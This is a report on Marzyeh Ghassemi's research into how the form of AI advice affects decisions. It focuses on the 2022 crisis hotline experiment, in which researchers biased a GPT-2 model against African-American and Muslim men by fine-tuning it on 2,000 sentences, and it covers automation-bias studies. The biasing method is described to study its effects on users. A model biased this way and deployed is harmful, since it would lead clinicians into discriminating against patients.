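# Marzyeh Ghassemi on prescriptive and descriptive AI advice

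## What prescriptive and descriptive advice are, and why Ghassemi compares them

Marzyeh Ghassemi is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies machine learning in health care, particularly models that work worse for some groups of patients than for others. Part of her research examines how doctors and others decide what to do with such a model's output. She argues that the harm from a biased or mistaken system depends partly on how it presents its advice. She and her colleagues have tested prescriptive advice, which names an action such as calling the police, against descriptive advice, which reports a risk such as violence and leaves the person to decide what to do.

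Problems with medical models start in the records they learn from. Late in Ghassemi's doctorate, a member of her thesis committee asked whether she had checked how well her model worked across different groups of people, as Nadis recounts in *The downside of machine learning in health care* (2022). She had measured performance over all patients together, and on a closer look the models often did worse for populations that included Black women. Some of the causes are faulty measurements. Pulse oximeters, which makers have calibrated mostly on light-skinned people, misread blood oxygen in people with darker skin, with the worst errors when oxygen is low. Other causes are differences in who gets care and when. Black patients in the United States often reach a doctor later, with more advanced pneumonia, so a model can learn to predict pneumonia in Black patients only when the disease is severe,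 an example Ghassemi gave in GBH's *Here's how the data fed into medical AI can help or hurt* (2026). Her research on language models points to a similar problem. Some patients could get much less supportive guidance because of the race a model perceives, she said in Community Jameel's *AI medical tools downplay symptoms in women and ethnic minorities*.

A clinician who thinks a colleague is careless or prejudiced can discount that colleague's opinion. According to Nadis, Ghassemi worries that a computer's output has a "sheen of objectivity", and that faulty records are much harder to find in the mass of data behind it.

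### The two forms of advice

The clearest definitions of prescriptive and descriptive advice come from an experiment that Ghassemi ran with four colleagues. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), participants read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Some saw a prescriptive recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a descriptive flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", when the model would have recommended the police, and no flag when it would have recommended medical help. Only the wording differed between the two forms, not the model or its judgement. Biased recommendations swayed the participants, but biased flags did not.

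Hammaad Adam, the lead author, explained the difference to Nadis (2022), in *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*. He said that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, whereas a flag leaves room for the reader's own interpretation. The same article gives an example from hiring, where software might tell an employer to "reject this applicant" or might attach a note about a "possible lack of experience". The two differ in more than wording, because the note gives the employer a reason that can be checked against the application.

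A flag also gives some guidance. The researchers had told participants to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent, so anyone who accepted the flag knew what to do next. With descriptive advice, the person had to make the last step of the reasoning, from risk to action, themselves.

Most real systems fall between these two. Adam and colleagues put risk scores near the descriptive end, because the probability of an event is not itself a recommendation. A score can become an instruction later, as in pretrial release decisions, where each score leads to a recommended action. Models that predict a treatment, such as whether a patient will need a breathing tube or intravenous fluids, are at the prescriptive end. The philosopher Jannik Zeiser, working independently of Ghassemi's group, makes nearly the same distinction in *Owning Decisions* (2024). He defines prescriptive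 systems as those that suggest concrete courses of action, and descriptive systems as those that supply information without direct reference to one. One of his prescriptive examples is a neural network for breast cancer that learns from past cases which therapy physicians chose. It gives each therapy a probability that physicians would choose it, and a doctor can read these probabilities as recommendations.

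The two accounts disagree about automatic diagnosis. Adam and colleagues class it with prescriptive recommendations. Zeiser counts the detection of disease as descriptive, since a doctor who accepts that a mole is "potentially cancerous" can still remove it, watch it or leave it alone. Both readings seem defensible, and which one fits depends on what the person using the output has to decide. A doctor choosing a treatment can use a diagnosis as a fact in that decision, but a radiologist whose whole task is to name the disease is being given the answer. Anyone applying the hotline result to medical imaging has to account for this difference, because the output of much imaging software is closer to the decision than a flag is.

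Zeiser also warns against treating descriptive output as neutral. Whoever builds the model chooses what it should detect, which data to sample and what standard of fairness to apply, and those choices reflect values that the user may not share. For a violence flag, someone had to decide what counts as violence and how much risk triggers the flag. The person who reads the flag chooses how to act, but that decision depends on all of those earlier choices, which the person usually doesn't know about.

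### Automation bias

Medical models mostly give advice, and the usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who can accept or reject each suggestion. This safeguard works only if the person catches the model's errors. The main reason to doubt that they will is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described this tendency in aviation and later in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no prompt came. Errors of omission matter for descriptive flags because a busy clinician can take a missing flag to mean that nothing is wrong.

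Seeing a wrong AI suggestion can sharply reduce even an experienced radiologist's accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. The system was a simulation with a high error rate, so the results provide little evidence of how often such mistakes happen in a working clinic.

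The order of events seems to be part of the mechanism. Doctors typically take a first look themselves before asking a colleague for advice, while software can show them its answer first. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Do as AI say* that seeing a diagnosis first may anchor physicians and lead them to look for features that fit it. Workload is another part. According to an issue brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), over-reliance grows under time pressure, and hospitals often bring in AI precisely to reduce workload, which gives clinicians a reason to review its output less carefully.

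Better software does not necessarily solve this. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase the bias, making users even less able to notice its rare failures. It also describes a looking-but-not-seeing effect, in which people open the information that would expose the error but make the error anyway. As of 2017, training users about the bias and prompting them to verify had had little success.

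Later evidence on training is no more encouraging. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial that recruited physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025, tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, they worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, and the group given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

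Bias against a group of patients is probably harder to catch than a plain mistake. A wrong reading of an X-ray contradicts something visible in that X-ray. But when a model recommends calling the police too often for Black men, its advice may look reasonable in each case. The pattern appears only when someone compares many cases, which a clinician dealing with one emergency can't do.

### Ghassemi's position

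Since at least September 2020, Ghassemi has argued against relying on model explanations, a common proposal for helping users tell good advice from bad. In a talk at the University of Toronto that month, she said that people over-trust AI when they believe the machine can do something they cannot, and when they expect it to reduce some risk, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. Emergency and intensive care often meet both conditions, and adding an explanation there may raise trust without raising accuracy.

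Her main example was a Microsoft Research study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In a series of experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the weight the model gave to each feature, while others saw the model as a black box. For two unusual apartments, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, the model's price was far too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct it.

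In MIT News' *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want* (2022), Ghassemi concludes from such work that explanations make experts and non-experts alike overconfident in a system's advice. The apartment study supports a narrower claim. Its participants did not follow the transparent model significantly more closely on ordinary apartments, as they might have if transparency had simply made them more confident in it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attributed the missed errors to information overload. When they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage essentially disappeared. People who made their own estimate before seeing the model's also corrected its mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments. These results weaken overconfidence as the explanation but help Ghassemi's wider case, because small changes in what people saw,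 and when, altered how well they caught the same error.

Ghassemi's second objection concerns the explanations themselves. Many are simplified copies of a larger model, and fidelity is how closely the copy matches the model. Her team measured fidelity for different groups of people in four datasets, on outcomes such as deaths in intensive care and bar exam results. *In bias we trust?* (Zewe, 2022) reports that fidelity was often much lower for disadvantaged groups, by up to 21%. Retraining narrowed the gaps but did not close them. Such explanations could mislead users most about the patients whom the model already serves worst.

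Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, have a different problem. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue, in a passage Zeiser quotes, that users need to know whether it was reasonable for the model to use a region, but a heat map shows only which regions influenced the prediction. Doctors have to judge for themselves whether the model's use of a region was reasonable, and those already inclined to trust the model will tend to decide that it was.

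Ghassemi still wants transparency. In the Toronto talk, she argued that explanations belong in audits, where people who understand both the model and the biases in clinical data can search for faults. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's account adds that doctors at the bedside need to know when the model is likely to be wrong. Her later proposal for labels on medical AI follows the same reasoning. In MIT News' *Should we label AI systems like prescription drugs?* (2024), she suggested that developers state approved and unapproved uses. For example, a model that drafts billing codes from a patient's notes might carry a warning that it overbills for certain conditions, and nobody should use it to decide who gets a referral to a specialist.

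*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026, tested something similar. It gave 72 physicians with AI training access to ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, with deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. That group reasoned significantly better. This is good evidence that what is displayed alongside advice can reduce automation bias, although the trial did not compare prescriptive with descriptive wording, and the cues added new information instead of rephrasing the advice.

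Ghassemi's case for studying presentation grew out of the same doubts. In the 2022 MIT News article, she said that researchers should put more effort into how decision makers receive information, and that a "pretty dashboard" proves nothing without measurable improvements in what people do. She returned to the theme in *Presentation matters for AI-generated clinical advice* (Ghassemi, 2023), a commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour*, though this account of her views does not draw on its text. In a February 2024 interview with the medical journal *JAMA*, she again said that how advice is presented is important for reducing harm, according to the summary in MIT Jameel Clinic's *AI Developers Should Understand the Risks of Deploying Their Clinical Tools*. The interview also covered automation bias. *“Healthy” Machine Learning Models Could Reduce Bias* (Wallace, 2024) reports from it that early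 studies found clinicians over-relied on the output even when they knew it could be wrong, which suggests that a general warning would not be enough.

Ghassemi is more tentative about descriptive advice than about explanations. The research summary on MIT CSAIL's *Marzyeh Ghassemi*, a profile page that her laboratory last updated in November 2025, says that "more work should be done" on how the delivery of advice can reduce the harm from biased AI, and gives descriptive presentation as one example. Her strongest reason for calling for this research came from the hotline experiment three years earlier.

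## The crisis hotline experiment of 2022

Adam and colleagues wanted to know whether advice from a biased model could make people's decisions discriminatory, and whether the form of the advice mattered. They set the experiment in a mental health emergency, where wrongly sending either medical staff or police can be dangerous. Medical staff may get hurt if the patient is violent, and a nonviolent patient may come to harm if police arrive. Prejudice can also affect the decision, because common stereotypes portray Black and Muslim men as threatening.

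### One trial, from call to decision

Each participant worked through eight call summaries online. Every summary described a man in a mental health emergency and gave his race as Caucasian or African-American. In an example from Nadis, an African-American man is at home in a delirious state and "has not consumed any drugs or alcohol, as he is a practicing Muslim". The summaries mentioned religion only for Muslim men, so the experiment compared men identified as Muslim with men of unstated religion.

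The researchers assigned race and religion at random for each participant and each summary. One person might read about a delirious African-American Muslim, while another read about the same emergency with a Caucasian man and no mention of religion. Some emergencies sound more threatening than others, and random assignment made it unlikely that African-American men would appear mostly in the alarming ones. If they had, a higher rate of police calls for them could have come from the emergencies described and not from their race.

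Next came the AI advice, which the software displayed in one of two forms:

| What the model suggested | Prescriptive recommendation | Descriptive flag |
|---|---|---|
| Police | "our model thinks you should call for police help" | "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence" |
| Medical help | A recommendation to call for medical help | No flag |

People who got prescriptive recommendations received an instruction with each of the eight summaries, while people in the descriptive groups saw a message only when the model judged the call to be risky.

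The participant then chose between medical help and the police, under instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent. According to Nadis, the researchers did not say which kind of model the advice came from, or that a model might be biased. Participants had little chance of working this out, since each saw only eight cases and never saw the same case with a different man.

### The biased and unbiased models

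The advice came from GPT-2, a language model trained on the text of 8 million web pages. Adam and colleagues biased it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples for a particular task. They needed only 2,000 short sentences. The biased model was much more likely to suggest calling the police when a summary described an African-American or Muslim man, while the unbiased model was equally likely to suggest this whatever the man's race or religion.

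The two models differed in one other way. On average, the biased model suggested the police more often than the unbiased one did.

The researchers created the bias on purpose but argue that it is realistic. They point to similar patterns in software for criminal justice and medicine, and to earlier research in which large language models persistently associated Muslims with violence when completing sentences.

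### Participants and groups

The experiment ran from May to December 2021, with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. The researchers recruited clinicians by emailing staff and residents (doctors in specialist training) at hospitals in the United States and Canada, and non-experts through Facebook, Reddit and university email lists. Recruiting openly on the internet brought in a lot of unusable data, so they removed suspected bots, people who finished in under five minutes, and duplicate responses. The duplicates included 15 responses from clinicians and 2,347 from non-experts, more than four times the number of non-experts they kept.

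They randomly divided the participants into five groups. To check whether people were already more inclined to call the police for some men than for others, they gave the baseline group no AI advice. Each of the other four groups got a different combination of model and form of advice.

| Group | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no AI advice | 102 | 108 |
| Unbiased model, prescriptive recommendations | 87 | 114 |
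| Biased model, prescriptive recommendations | 90 | 103 |
| Unbiased model, descriptive flags | 80 | 94 |
| Biased model, descriptive flags | 79 | 97 |

Nobody switched groups partway. A participant who started with flags from the biased model got its flags for all eight summaries.

### Odds ratios and the statistical model

Adam and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. *Measuring dichotomous outcomes using risk ratios, odds ratios, and the risk difference* (Richardson, Dwan and Kanellopoulou, 2023) gives the example of 200 patients, 150 of whom return to hospital after an operation. The odds of returning are 150 to 50, or 3. An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another. A value of 1 means no difference, above 1 means the event is more likely in the first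 condition, and below 1 means it is less likely.

Suppose a participant has a 40% chance of calling the police when a summary describes a Caucasian man. The odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. If the odds ratio for African-American men is 1.54, the odds for an African-American man in the same situation are 0.67 × 1.54, or about 1.03, which is a probability of about 51%. If the initial probability were 10%, the same odds ratio would raise it only to about 15%.

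In the hypothetical example, an odds ratio of 1.54 therefore means a police call is about 1.27 times as likely, not 1.54 times. The two measures can differ much more. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* discusses a subsidy for malaria tests with an odds ratio of 2.7, although people who received the subsidy were only 1.45 times as likely to take a test.

Each odds ratio comes with a 95% confidence interval, a margin of error around the estimate. Richardson and colleagues write that, broadly speaking, one can be 95% certain that the true value lies inside this interval. When the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference, and researchers call the result not statistically significant.

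The calculation also has to allow for the fact that each person made eight decisions. Some people are quick to call the police whatever they read, and some emergencies sound dangerous to nearly everyone. Adam and colleagues handled both with a mixed logistic model, which in outline looks like this:

log odds of calling the police = a + b × (African-American) + c × (Muslim) + participant adjustment + summary adjustment

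Each term in brackets is 1 if the description fits the man and 0 if it doesn't. The participant adjustment raises or lowers the odds for one person across all eight summaries, and the summary adjustment does the same for one emergency across all the people who read it. After these adjustments, b measures the effect of race and c the effect of religion. Because the model uses the logarithm of the odds, the odds ratio for race is e raised to the power b, so a b of 0.43 gives an odds ratio of 1.54.

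These adjustments, called random intercepts, treat the participants and summaries as samples from larger populations. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that this lets researchers generalise beyond the people and items they tested. The resulting odds ratio describes a change for an individual participant. The effect averaged over a population is generally smaller, according to *Use of a health information exchange system*, a study of emergency care for children that used a similar model. The rise from 40% to 51% is therefore a change in one person's chance of calling the police over one emergency, and the share of police calls in a group would usually rise somewhat less.

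### The effect of race and religion on police calls

The researchers fitted the model separately for clinicians and non-experts in each of the five groups. In the table below, an odds ratio above 1 means participants were more likely to call the police for an African-American man than for a Caucasian man, or for a Muslim man than for a man of unstated religion. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and statistically significant results are in bold.

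| Group | Clinicians: African-American | Clinicians: Muslim | Non-experts: African-American | Non-experts: Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) |
| Unbiased, prescriptive | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 0.89 (0.66–1.20) | 1.07 (0.79–1.46) |
| Biased, prescriptive | **1.54 (1.06–2.25)** | **1.49 (1.01–2.21)** | **1.55 (1.13–2.11)** | **1.72 (1.24–2.38)** |
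| Unbiased, descriptive | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.14 (0.82–1.58) | 0.78 (0.56–1.10) |
| Biased, descriptive | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Without AI advice, participants showed no significant disparity by race or religion. Three of the four baseline estimates are below 1, and the one closest to significance, for non-experts and Muslim men, points towards fewer police calls for Muslims. Adam told Nadis that this doesn't mean people are unbiased in general, since the summaries may have conveyed race and religion too weakly to bring out prejudice.

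When the biased model gave prescriptive recommendations, however, both clinicians and non-experts became significantly more likely to call the police for African-American men and for Muslim men. The evidence is firmer for the non-experts, because both of the clinicians' intervals come close to 1, and the one for Muslim men starts at 1.01.

The same biased model produced no significant disparity when its output appeared as flags, although this does not show that the effect was zero. The four estimates under biased flags range from 0.79 to 1.12, and two are below 1. Neither form of advice led to a significant disparity when it came from the unbiased model.

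In the biased groups, a man's race could affect the decision directly, by swaying the participant, or indirectly, by changing the model's suggestion, which the participant then followed. The odds ratios above combine both effects. Since the baseline group showed no direct effect, the disparity under prescriptive recommendations probably arose because participants followed the model. The researchers tested this by measuring adherence.

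### Adherence to the AI's suggestions

Adherence here means how much an AI suggestion to call the police raised the odds that the participant did so. For participants who saw flags, a flag counted as the suggestion. Adam and colleagues estimated adherence with a second set of mixed logistic models, in which the AI's suggestion replaced the man's race and religion. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the suggestion made no difference.

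| Group | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, prescriptive | **2.74 (1.76–4.25)** | **2.87 (1.95–4.21)** |
| Biased, prescriptive | **2.82 (1.81–4.40)** | **3.82 (2.66–5.48)** |
| Unbiased, descriptive | **1.57 (1.04–2.38)** | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) |
| Biased, descriptive | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

Prescriptive recommendations had a large effect, with odds ratios of 2.82 for clinicians and 3.82 for non-experts. If a participant had a 40% chance of calling the police when the biased model recommended medical help, that chance would rise to about 65% for a clinician and 72% for a non-expert when it recommended the police. Flags from the biased model had no detectable effect on either group.

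Participants also followed prescriptive recommendations from the unbiased model, and clinicians followed them about as strongly as they followed the biased model's. Unlike the biased model's recommendations, these produced no racial or religious disparity, because the unbiased model suggested calling the police equally often for all the men.

A hypothetical example shows how following a biased model can bias the decisions of a person with no prejudice of their own. Suppose the model recommends calling the police for 70% of African-American men and 30% of Caucasian men, and a participant calls the police 65% of the time when the model recommends it and 40% of the time when it doesn't, regardless of the man's race. That participant will call the police for 57.5% of the African-American men and 47.5% of the Caucasian men, an odds ratio of about 1.5. A participant who ignores the model and calls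 the police 40% of the time will treat both groups alike.

Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent, with an odds ratio of 1.57, while the effect on non-experts was small and not significant. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be more used to decision-support software. They take the result as a sign that descriptive advice can still help, even though its influence is weaker. There is no clear evidence that flags from either model influenced the non-experts.

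Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags but ignored the biased model's. The researchers' tentative explanation is that the biased model flagged so many calls that its suggestions came to seem unreasonable.

### The researchers' conclusions

The first of Adam and colleagues' three main conclusions is that language models are easy to bias. Developers commonly fine-tune an existing model for a task and then put it into use. In the experiment, fine-tuning on only 2,000 sentences was enough to bias a model, which could happen in practice through malice or carelessness. Adam and colleagues therefore call for thorough and continual audits of models in use, for inaccuracy as well as bias.

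They also conclude that the form of advice matters, since flags left people room to use their own judgement. They recommend that developers test several ways of presenting a model's output before deploying it. Adam told Nadis that presenting the output differently can limit the harm from a biased model, "though not necessarily eliminate" it.

The third conclusion is that a biased model can mislead people who showed no bias without it, and that clinical expertise does not protect them. The disparities among clinicians were not clearly smaller than those among non-experts. The researchers compare choosing between an ambulance and the police, which is not strictly a medical decision, to choices clinicians face with potentially violent patients, such as whether to use restraints or call armed hospital guards. Besides audits and tests of presentation, they suggest letting clinicians discuss cases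 with peers, which an earlier experiment found could reduce race and gender bias in treatment recommendations.

The disparities under biased prescriptive advice remained significant when the researchers controlled for participants' own race, gender and attitudes to policing. The team also presented the work at two workshops of NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, as *Just Following AI Orders: When Unbiased People Are Influenced by Biased AI* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022). Its abstract reports the same main findings as the journal article. The researchers have made the anonymised responses public, so others can check the analysis.

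## How far the experiment supports descriptive advice

Adam's explanation is that a flag leaves room for interpretation, so people can weigh it against the case and reject it when it looks wrong. The results also fit a simpler account, in which flags have less influence whether the advice is good or bad. Under both accounts, participants should ignore biased flags. The accounts differ over the unbiased model, because people who use their judgement should still follow its flags to some extent.

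Even the unbiased model's flags had no clear effect on the non-experts (odds ratio 1.18), which fits the simpler account better. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags (1.57) but not the biased model's, so they look more like the people Adam describes.

Adam and colleagues tentatively suggest that the biased model flagged too many calls to seem reasonable. But that doesn't easily explain why clinicians still followed the same model's instructions to call the police, which were just as frequent. If the number of flags did alert clinicians to the bias, the protection may be fragile, because a biased model could flag an ordinary number of calls, too many of them about Black men and too few about white men, and clinicians might never notice.

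### A direct comparison of the two forms

The experiment's main result is a significant disparity under biased instructions and a non-significant one under biased flags. That doesn't establish that the two disparities differ. *Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) gives an example of this problem from trials of hormone replacement therapy. The therapy reduced fractures significantly in younger women (relative risk 0.67) but not in older women (relative risk 0.88). When Altman and Bland compared the two figures directly, the difference was well within what chance could produce (P = 0.2).

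Their method works for any two odds ratios from separate groups of people:

z = (ln OR1 − ln OR2) / √(SE1² + SE2²)

SE = (ln upper limit − ln lower limit) / 3.92

SE is the standard error, which measures each estimate's uncertainty, and the limits are the ends of the estimate's 95% confidence interval. On the log scale, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so its full width is 3.92 standard errors. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

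Among clinicians, the biased model's instructions gave an odds ratio of 1.54 for race (log 0.43, standard error 0.19), and its flags gave 1.12 (log 0.11, standard error 0.20). The difference between the logs is 0.32, with a standard error of 0.28, so z is about 1.2.

Adam and colleagues do not report this comparison. The last two columns below are approximate and were calculated for this report from their rounded, published figures. The ratio is the odds ratio under biased instructions divided by the odds ratio under biased flags.

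| Outcome | Biased instructions | Biased flags | Ratio (95% interval) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial disparity, clinicians | 1.54 | 1.12 | 1.38 (0.80–2.36) | 1.2 |
| Religious disparity, clinicians | 1.49 | 0.79 | 1.89 (1.08–3.30) | 2.2 |
| Racial disparity, non-experts | 1.55 | 1.02 | 1.52 (0.96–2.40) | 1.8 |
| Religious disparity, non-experts | 1.72 | 0.83 | 2.07 (1.28–3.35) | 3.0 |
| Adherence, clinicians | 2.82 | 0.87 | 3.24 (1.75–5.99) | 3.8 |
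| Adherence, non-experts | 3.82 | 0.99 | 3.86 (2.31–6.45) | 5.2 |

The experiment provides good evidence that people adhere less to descriptive advice. Participants followed the biased model far more closely when it gave instructions, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance in either sample.

The fall in disparity is less certain. It is significant for religion among both clinicians and non-experts, but for race only when the two samples are pooled, which gives a z of about 2.1. With four disparity comparisons, a cautious analyst would use a stricter threshold than 1.96, and only the non-experts' result for religion would clearly pass it. But the race results are poor evidence that the form of advice made no difference, because these tests often miss real differences, as Altman and Bland point out. The adherence results also give an indirect reason to expect a smaller disparity,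 since people who ignore a biased model don't pick up its bias.

The same method roughly tests the simpler account. Switching from instructions to flags also weakened the unbiased model's influence, clearly for non-experts (z about 3.2) and less clearly for clinicians (z about 1.8). If flags help people discount bad advice in particular, the switch should have weakened the biased model's influence more. It did in both samples, but the difference was not significant (z about 1.4 for clinicians and 1.2 for non-experts). Even the difference between clinicians' responses to unbiased and biased flags falls just short of significance (z about 1.95).

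The experiment doesn't show whether participants judged the flags critically or ignored them. Adam and colleagues write that flags let participants "retain their original, unbiased decision-making", but they would also have done so if they had ignored the flags.

### Differences besides the wording

Under the participants' instructions, a violence flag implied the same action as a recommendation to call the police, which makes the drop in adherence more striking.

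The two forms of advice differed more when the model judged the risk to be low, because only the prescriptive groups then saw a message. Adherence compares decisions after a police suggestion with decisions after a medical one. The prescriptive groups saw opposing messages in these two cases, while the descriptive groups saw either a flag or no message.

Suppose a participant would call the police 50% of the time without advice, 61% when told to call the police, and 39% when told to call for medical help. The odds ratio between the two instructions is about 2.4. Without the medical instruction, the comparison is between 61% and 50%, and the odds ratio is about 1.6, even though the police instruction is just as persuasive. The clinicians' figures for the unbiased model are similar, at 2.74 for instructions and 1.57 for flags. The lack of a second message with flags could therefore explain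 much of the gap between those figures.

It can't explain the results for the biased model in the same way. If biased flags had half the effect of biased instructions on the log scale, their odds ratios would have been about 1.7 for clinicians and 2.0 for non-experts. They were 0.87 and 0.99, and both confidence intervals lie below the predicted values. A cleaner experiment would show a message such as "low risk of violence" whenever the model didn't raise a flag.

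### Identity cues and written scenarios

Adam and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have shown prejudice if a subtler cue, such as a name, an accent or a photograph, had suggested race or religion instead of an outright statement. They leave that test to future work.

This limitation affects the case for flags as well as the baseline result. Flags leave people to their own judgement, so they protect patients only as far as that judgement is fair. If the participants had been prejudiced, biased flags might have left their prejudice in place. An unbiased model might then have produced fairer decisions by giving firm instructions than by giving flags.

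Participants also read short written summaries instead of speaking with callers, and they were not responsible for real patients. Eight decisions are too few to show how staff would respond after months of use, when they may have learned to trust a system or ignore it.

The published results show whether participants treated similar men differently, but they include no outcomes showing whether a given man needed the police. Flags could have reduced discrimination while leading people to miss men who were dangerous, and the odds ratios would not show it.

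Adam and colleagues allow for some of this uncertainty by calling for audits and for testing, before deployment, how advice is presented. They point to RCRAFT, a framework for presenting information from automated decision aids, as a way to choose among forms of advice. Testing the presentation would show a hospital whether its own staff use the flags or ignore them. But the test would need cases with known answers, because low adherence is good only when the model is wrong.

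### Replications and related studies

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication, meaning a new experiment that presents advice from a biased and an unbiased model in both prescriptive and descriptive forms. Several studies have tested related comparisons, and some measured whether people were right.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 lay participants sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Others could explore the evidence and its uncertainty without a recommendation, and a control group had no AI. The analysis separated sensitivity, which is how well people tell real themes from false ones, from the threshold, which is how much evidence they want before saying yes:

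sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts 70% of real themes and 30% of false ones has a sensitivity of about 1.05 and a threshold of 0. Someone who accepts 80% of real themes and 42% of false ones has almost the same sensitivity but a threshold of about −0.32, so they accept themes on weaker evidence.

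Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with the control group, and by 0.34 when they came with an explanation. Without a recommendation, the threshold fell by 0.09, which was not significant. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. A plausible mechanism for the hotline result is therefore that an instruction makes people readier to call the police but no better at judging who is dangerous. But Benk and Miller compare each design with the control group, so their case for leaving out recommendations has the same weakness as the hotline contrast.

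*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence in favour of recommendations. The study asked 35 trauma providers to decide, under time pressure, whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. One display organised the patient's information, and another added a risk prediction and a recommendation, which was wrong a quarter of the time. Compared with no AI, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with recommendations (95% interval 1.21–2.70) and 1.26 times as high with information alone (0.79–1.98). The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.44, 0.96–2.14). The recommendations also arrived after many participants had already decided, unlike an instruction read before the choice. Still, the study gives a reason not to assume that clinicians would decide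 equally well without recommendations.

Flags can help when people have the skill to use them. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, an article in INSEAD Knowledge, describes a chess experiment its writers ran with about 300 players. At critical moments, a highly accurate AI either revealed the best move or only marked the moment as critical. Players did better with either kind of help than with none. Revealed moves helped more immediately, but players then did worse on the moves that followed, whereas alerts led to stronger play afterwards. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a revealed move from an alert alone, and novices got less. The clinicians and non-experts in the hotline experiment may have differed for a similar reason, although a violence flag hints at the answer and a chess alert only shows when to pay attention.

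The closest evidence from real decisions comes from bail hearings in Kentucky. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied judges who could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss court. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation that judges not require money bail when the predicted risk was low or moderate. Lenient decisions in such cases rose by 50%. The policy also required judges to consider the risk, so part of the rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored the predictions. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases, and put the effect of the recommendations themselves at 30–40% for cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

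The Kentucky result supports the claim that recommending an action has an effect beyond that of reporting a risk, but Albright explains the effect differently from Adam. In Albright's explanation, a judge who follows a recommendation and turns out to be wrong can share the blame with whoever designed it. Hotline participants couldn't be held liable for their decisions, so blame probably doesn't explain their behaviour. Hospital staff can be held liable, and some of Mastrianni and colleagues' participants worried that ignoring an AI recommendation could bring legal consequences.

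The Kentucky example also shows how an institution can turn descriptive advice into prescriptive advice without changing the model or its display. If a hospital required staff to call security for every patient with a violence flag, the screen would still show only a risk, but staff would have little of the freedom to interpret it that Adam describes.

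## Experiments on X-rays and skin disease

Ghassemi also co-authored three experiments on medical images. The advice in these experiments was always a diagnosis, so they don't repeat the comparison between prescriptive and descriptive advice. The researchers instead varied who the advice supposedly came from, what explanation came with it, and whether people saw it before or after deciding for themselves. Unlike the hotline calls, the images had known diagnoses, so these experiments also show whether advice made people more accurate.

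### Chest X-rays

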